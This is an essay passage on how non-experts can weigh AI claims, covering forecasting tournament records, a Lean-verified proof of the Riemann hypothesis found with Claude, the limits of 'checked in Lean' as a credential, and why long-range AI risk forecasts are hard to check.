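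The idea of epistemic trespassing, or passing judgment outside one's expertise, is hardest to apply to AI where no established field has the evidence. Researchers study whether people could control an AI much more capable than themselves, but they have no such system to observe, so anyone who answers confidently is to some extent going beyond their expertise.

### What specialists and forecasters predicted

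Goldman explains how a novice can judge a track record without becoming an expert. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether a solar eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Many predictions about AI were for dates that have now passed, so readers can check them in the same way.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions.

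| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists underestimated it by less. This is some reason to trust AI specialists over general forecasters on AI benchmarks. But faster progress in language models would raise all four outcomes, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests.

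Another possible explanation for the specialists' lead on AI is that specialists tend to expect faster progress in their own technology. That would also explain why they did worse on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and specialists overestimated it by more.

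Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a reader would usually get a more accurate forecast from a survey than from one quoted expert, whatever the expert's title.

A later survey also underestimated progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The question's wording comes from LEAP (2025), the report on the institute's long-running expert panel. According to Bazir's summary, the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

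About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. This doesn't prove that the experts were badly wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But if they had spread that 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given the first year no more than about 5%.

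A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

Famous people's public forecasts may err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found that four had failed, including Hinton's on radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site names no author, its sample is tiny, and it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. But reporters are drawn to such predictions too, so the forecasts readers see in the news could be too bold even while most specialists are too cautious.

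### When a computer can check the claim

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. There were many reasons not to take the announcement on his word. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge was a serious mathematician with a Harvard fellowship, but he worked for the company whose product he was praising, and the company had gone public the day before. He also wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

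Within about a day, credentials were no longer needed to judge whether the proof was correct, because Alpöge had released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check rejects an error whether a famous mathematician or an amateur made it.

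The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof on 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
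- Several proof checkers, some by different programmers in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last point meets Goldman's condition for agreement to count as evidence. If a fault in one checker let a mistake through, a separately written checker would probably have caught it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) listed successful checks from MIT by the day of the announcement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran others at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them.

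Some headlines focused on the speaker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) came out on the first day and reported that nobody had independently verified the claim, so attributing it to the researcher was sensible. But Moon's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* (2026) was published about six hours after the certification, so "employee claims" suggested a doubt that the checks had already removed.

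Readers couldn't have relied on the company's name either. In August 2026, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. The November claim involved the same company, AI and problem, but it came with a proof that others could check. Similarly, OpenAI's Erdős claim of October 2025 failed as soon as someone looked at what the model had found.

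"Checked in Lean" can become a misleading credential. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had confirmed the whole paper.

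Xena's author, a Lean specialist, also describes refusing to vouch for another of Anthropic's formal proofs, of Fermat's Last Theorem, until he had seen its 13 million lines of code compile. The company had to lend him a much more powerful computer to do this. An endorsement has a high likelihood ratio when it comes from someone who withholds it until he has checked.

The certification covers the theorem but not how Alpöge and Claude found it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reckons the code is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, and that length shows that an AI wrote most of it. The claim that Claude supplied the decisive idea comes from Alpöge. He gave up personal credit by saying so, which makes the claim more believable, although it also makes his employer's product look good.

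### Tests of ability and forecasts of risk

Few claims about AI come with a proof, so the best substitute for authority is usually a test by someone outside the company. Even a small test can outweigh a lot of testimony. Suppose an outside tester gives the accounting system 20 companies' accounts and it gets at least 18 right. A system that is right 90% of the time would do this about two times in three, while one that is right half the time would do it about once in 5,000. If those are the only two possibilities, the result should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to more than 99%. More than seven independent experts would all have to say yes to justify as large a change.

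That calculation assumes the test was sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it was flawed in a way that would let any system pass, perhaps because the accounts were in the system's training data. Then the result should raise the probability only to 78%. Running more accounts through the same flawed test wouldn't help. So the tester's competence and independence still matter, and a reader should want to know who chose the accounts, who paid for the test, and whether a second tester got the same result with different accounts.

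A test result also applies only to similar tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cover every nontrivial zero of the zeta function, but a test on 20 small companies is weak evidence about a multinational bank. Anyone who uses that test to forecast mass unemployment among accountants is again relying on judgment.

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. If someone puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 10%, nothing that happens before then is likely to show whether 10% was right. Survival wouldn't refute the estimate, because the forecaster thought survival was nine times as likely as extinction, and nobody would be left to check it if extinction did happen.

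Success at short-range forecasts doesn't help much in choosing whom to believe about long-term risks. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have since been resolved had almost no correlation with how large they thought those risks were. The people who were right about AI winning olympiad medals may have been better informed about AI progress, but that doesn't make them right about whether humans can control future AI systems.

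Readers are left with the weaker items on Goldman's list, such as arguments, interests and the number of experts who agree. They can also look for predictions that follow from a forecaster's reasons and can be checked sooner. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control should be able to say what weaker systems will do first, in which tests and by when, while a person who thinks the danger is imaginary should be able to say which results would change their mind. A few such forecasts are on record. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and specialists gave 9%.
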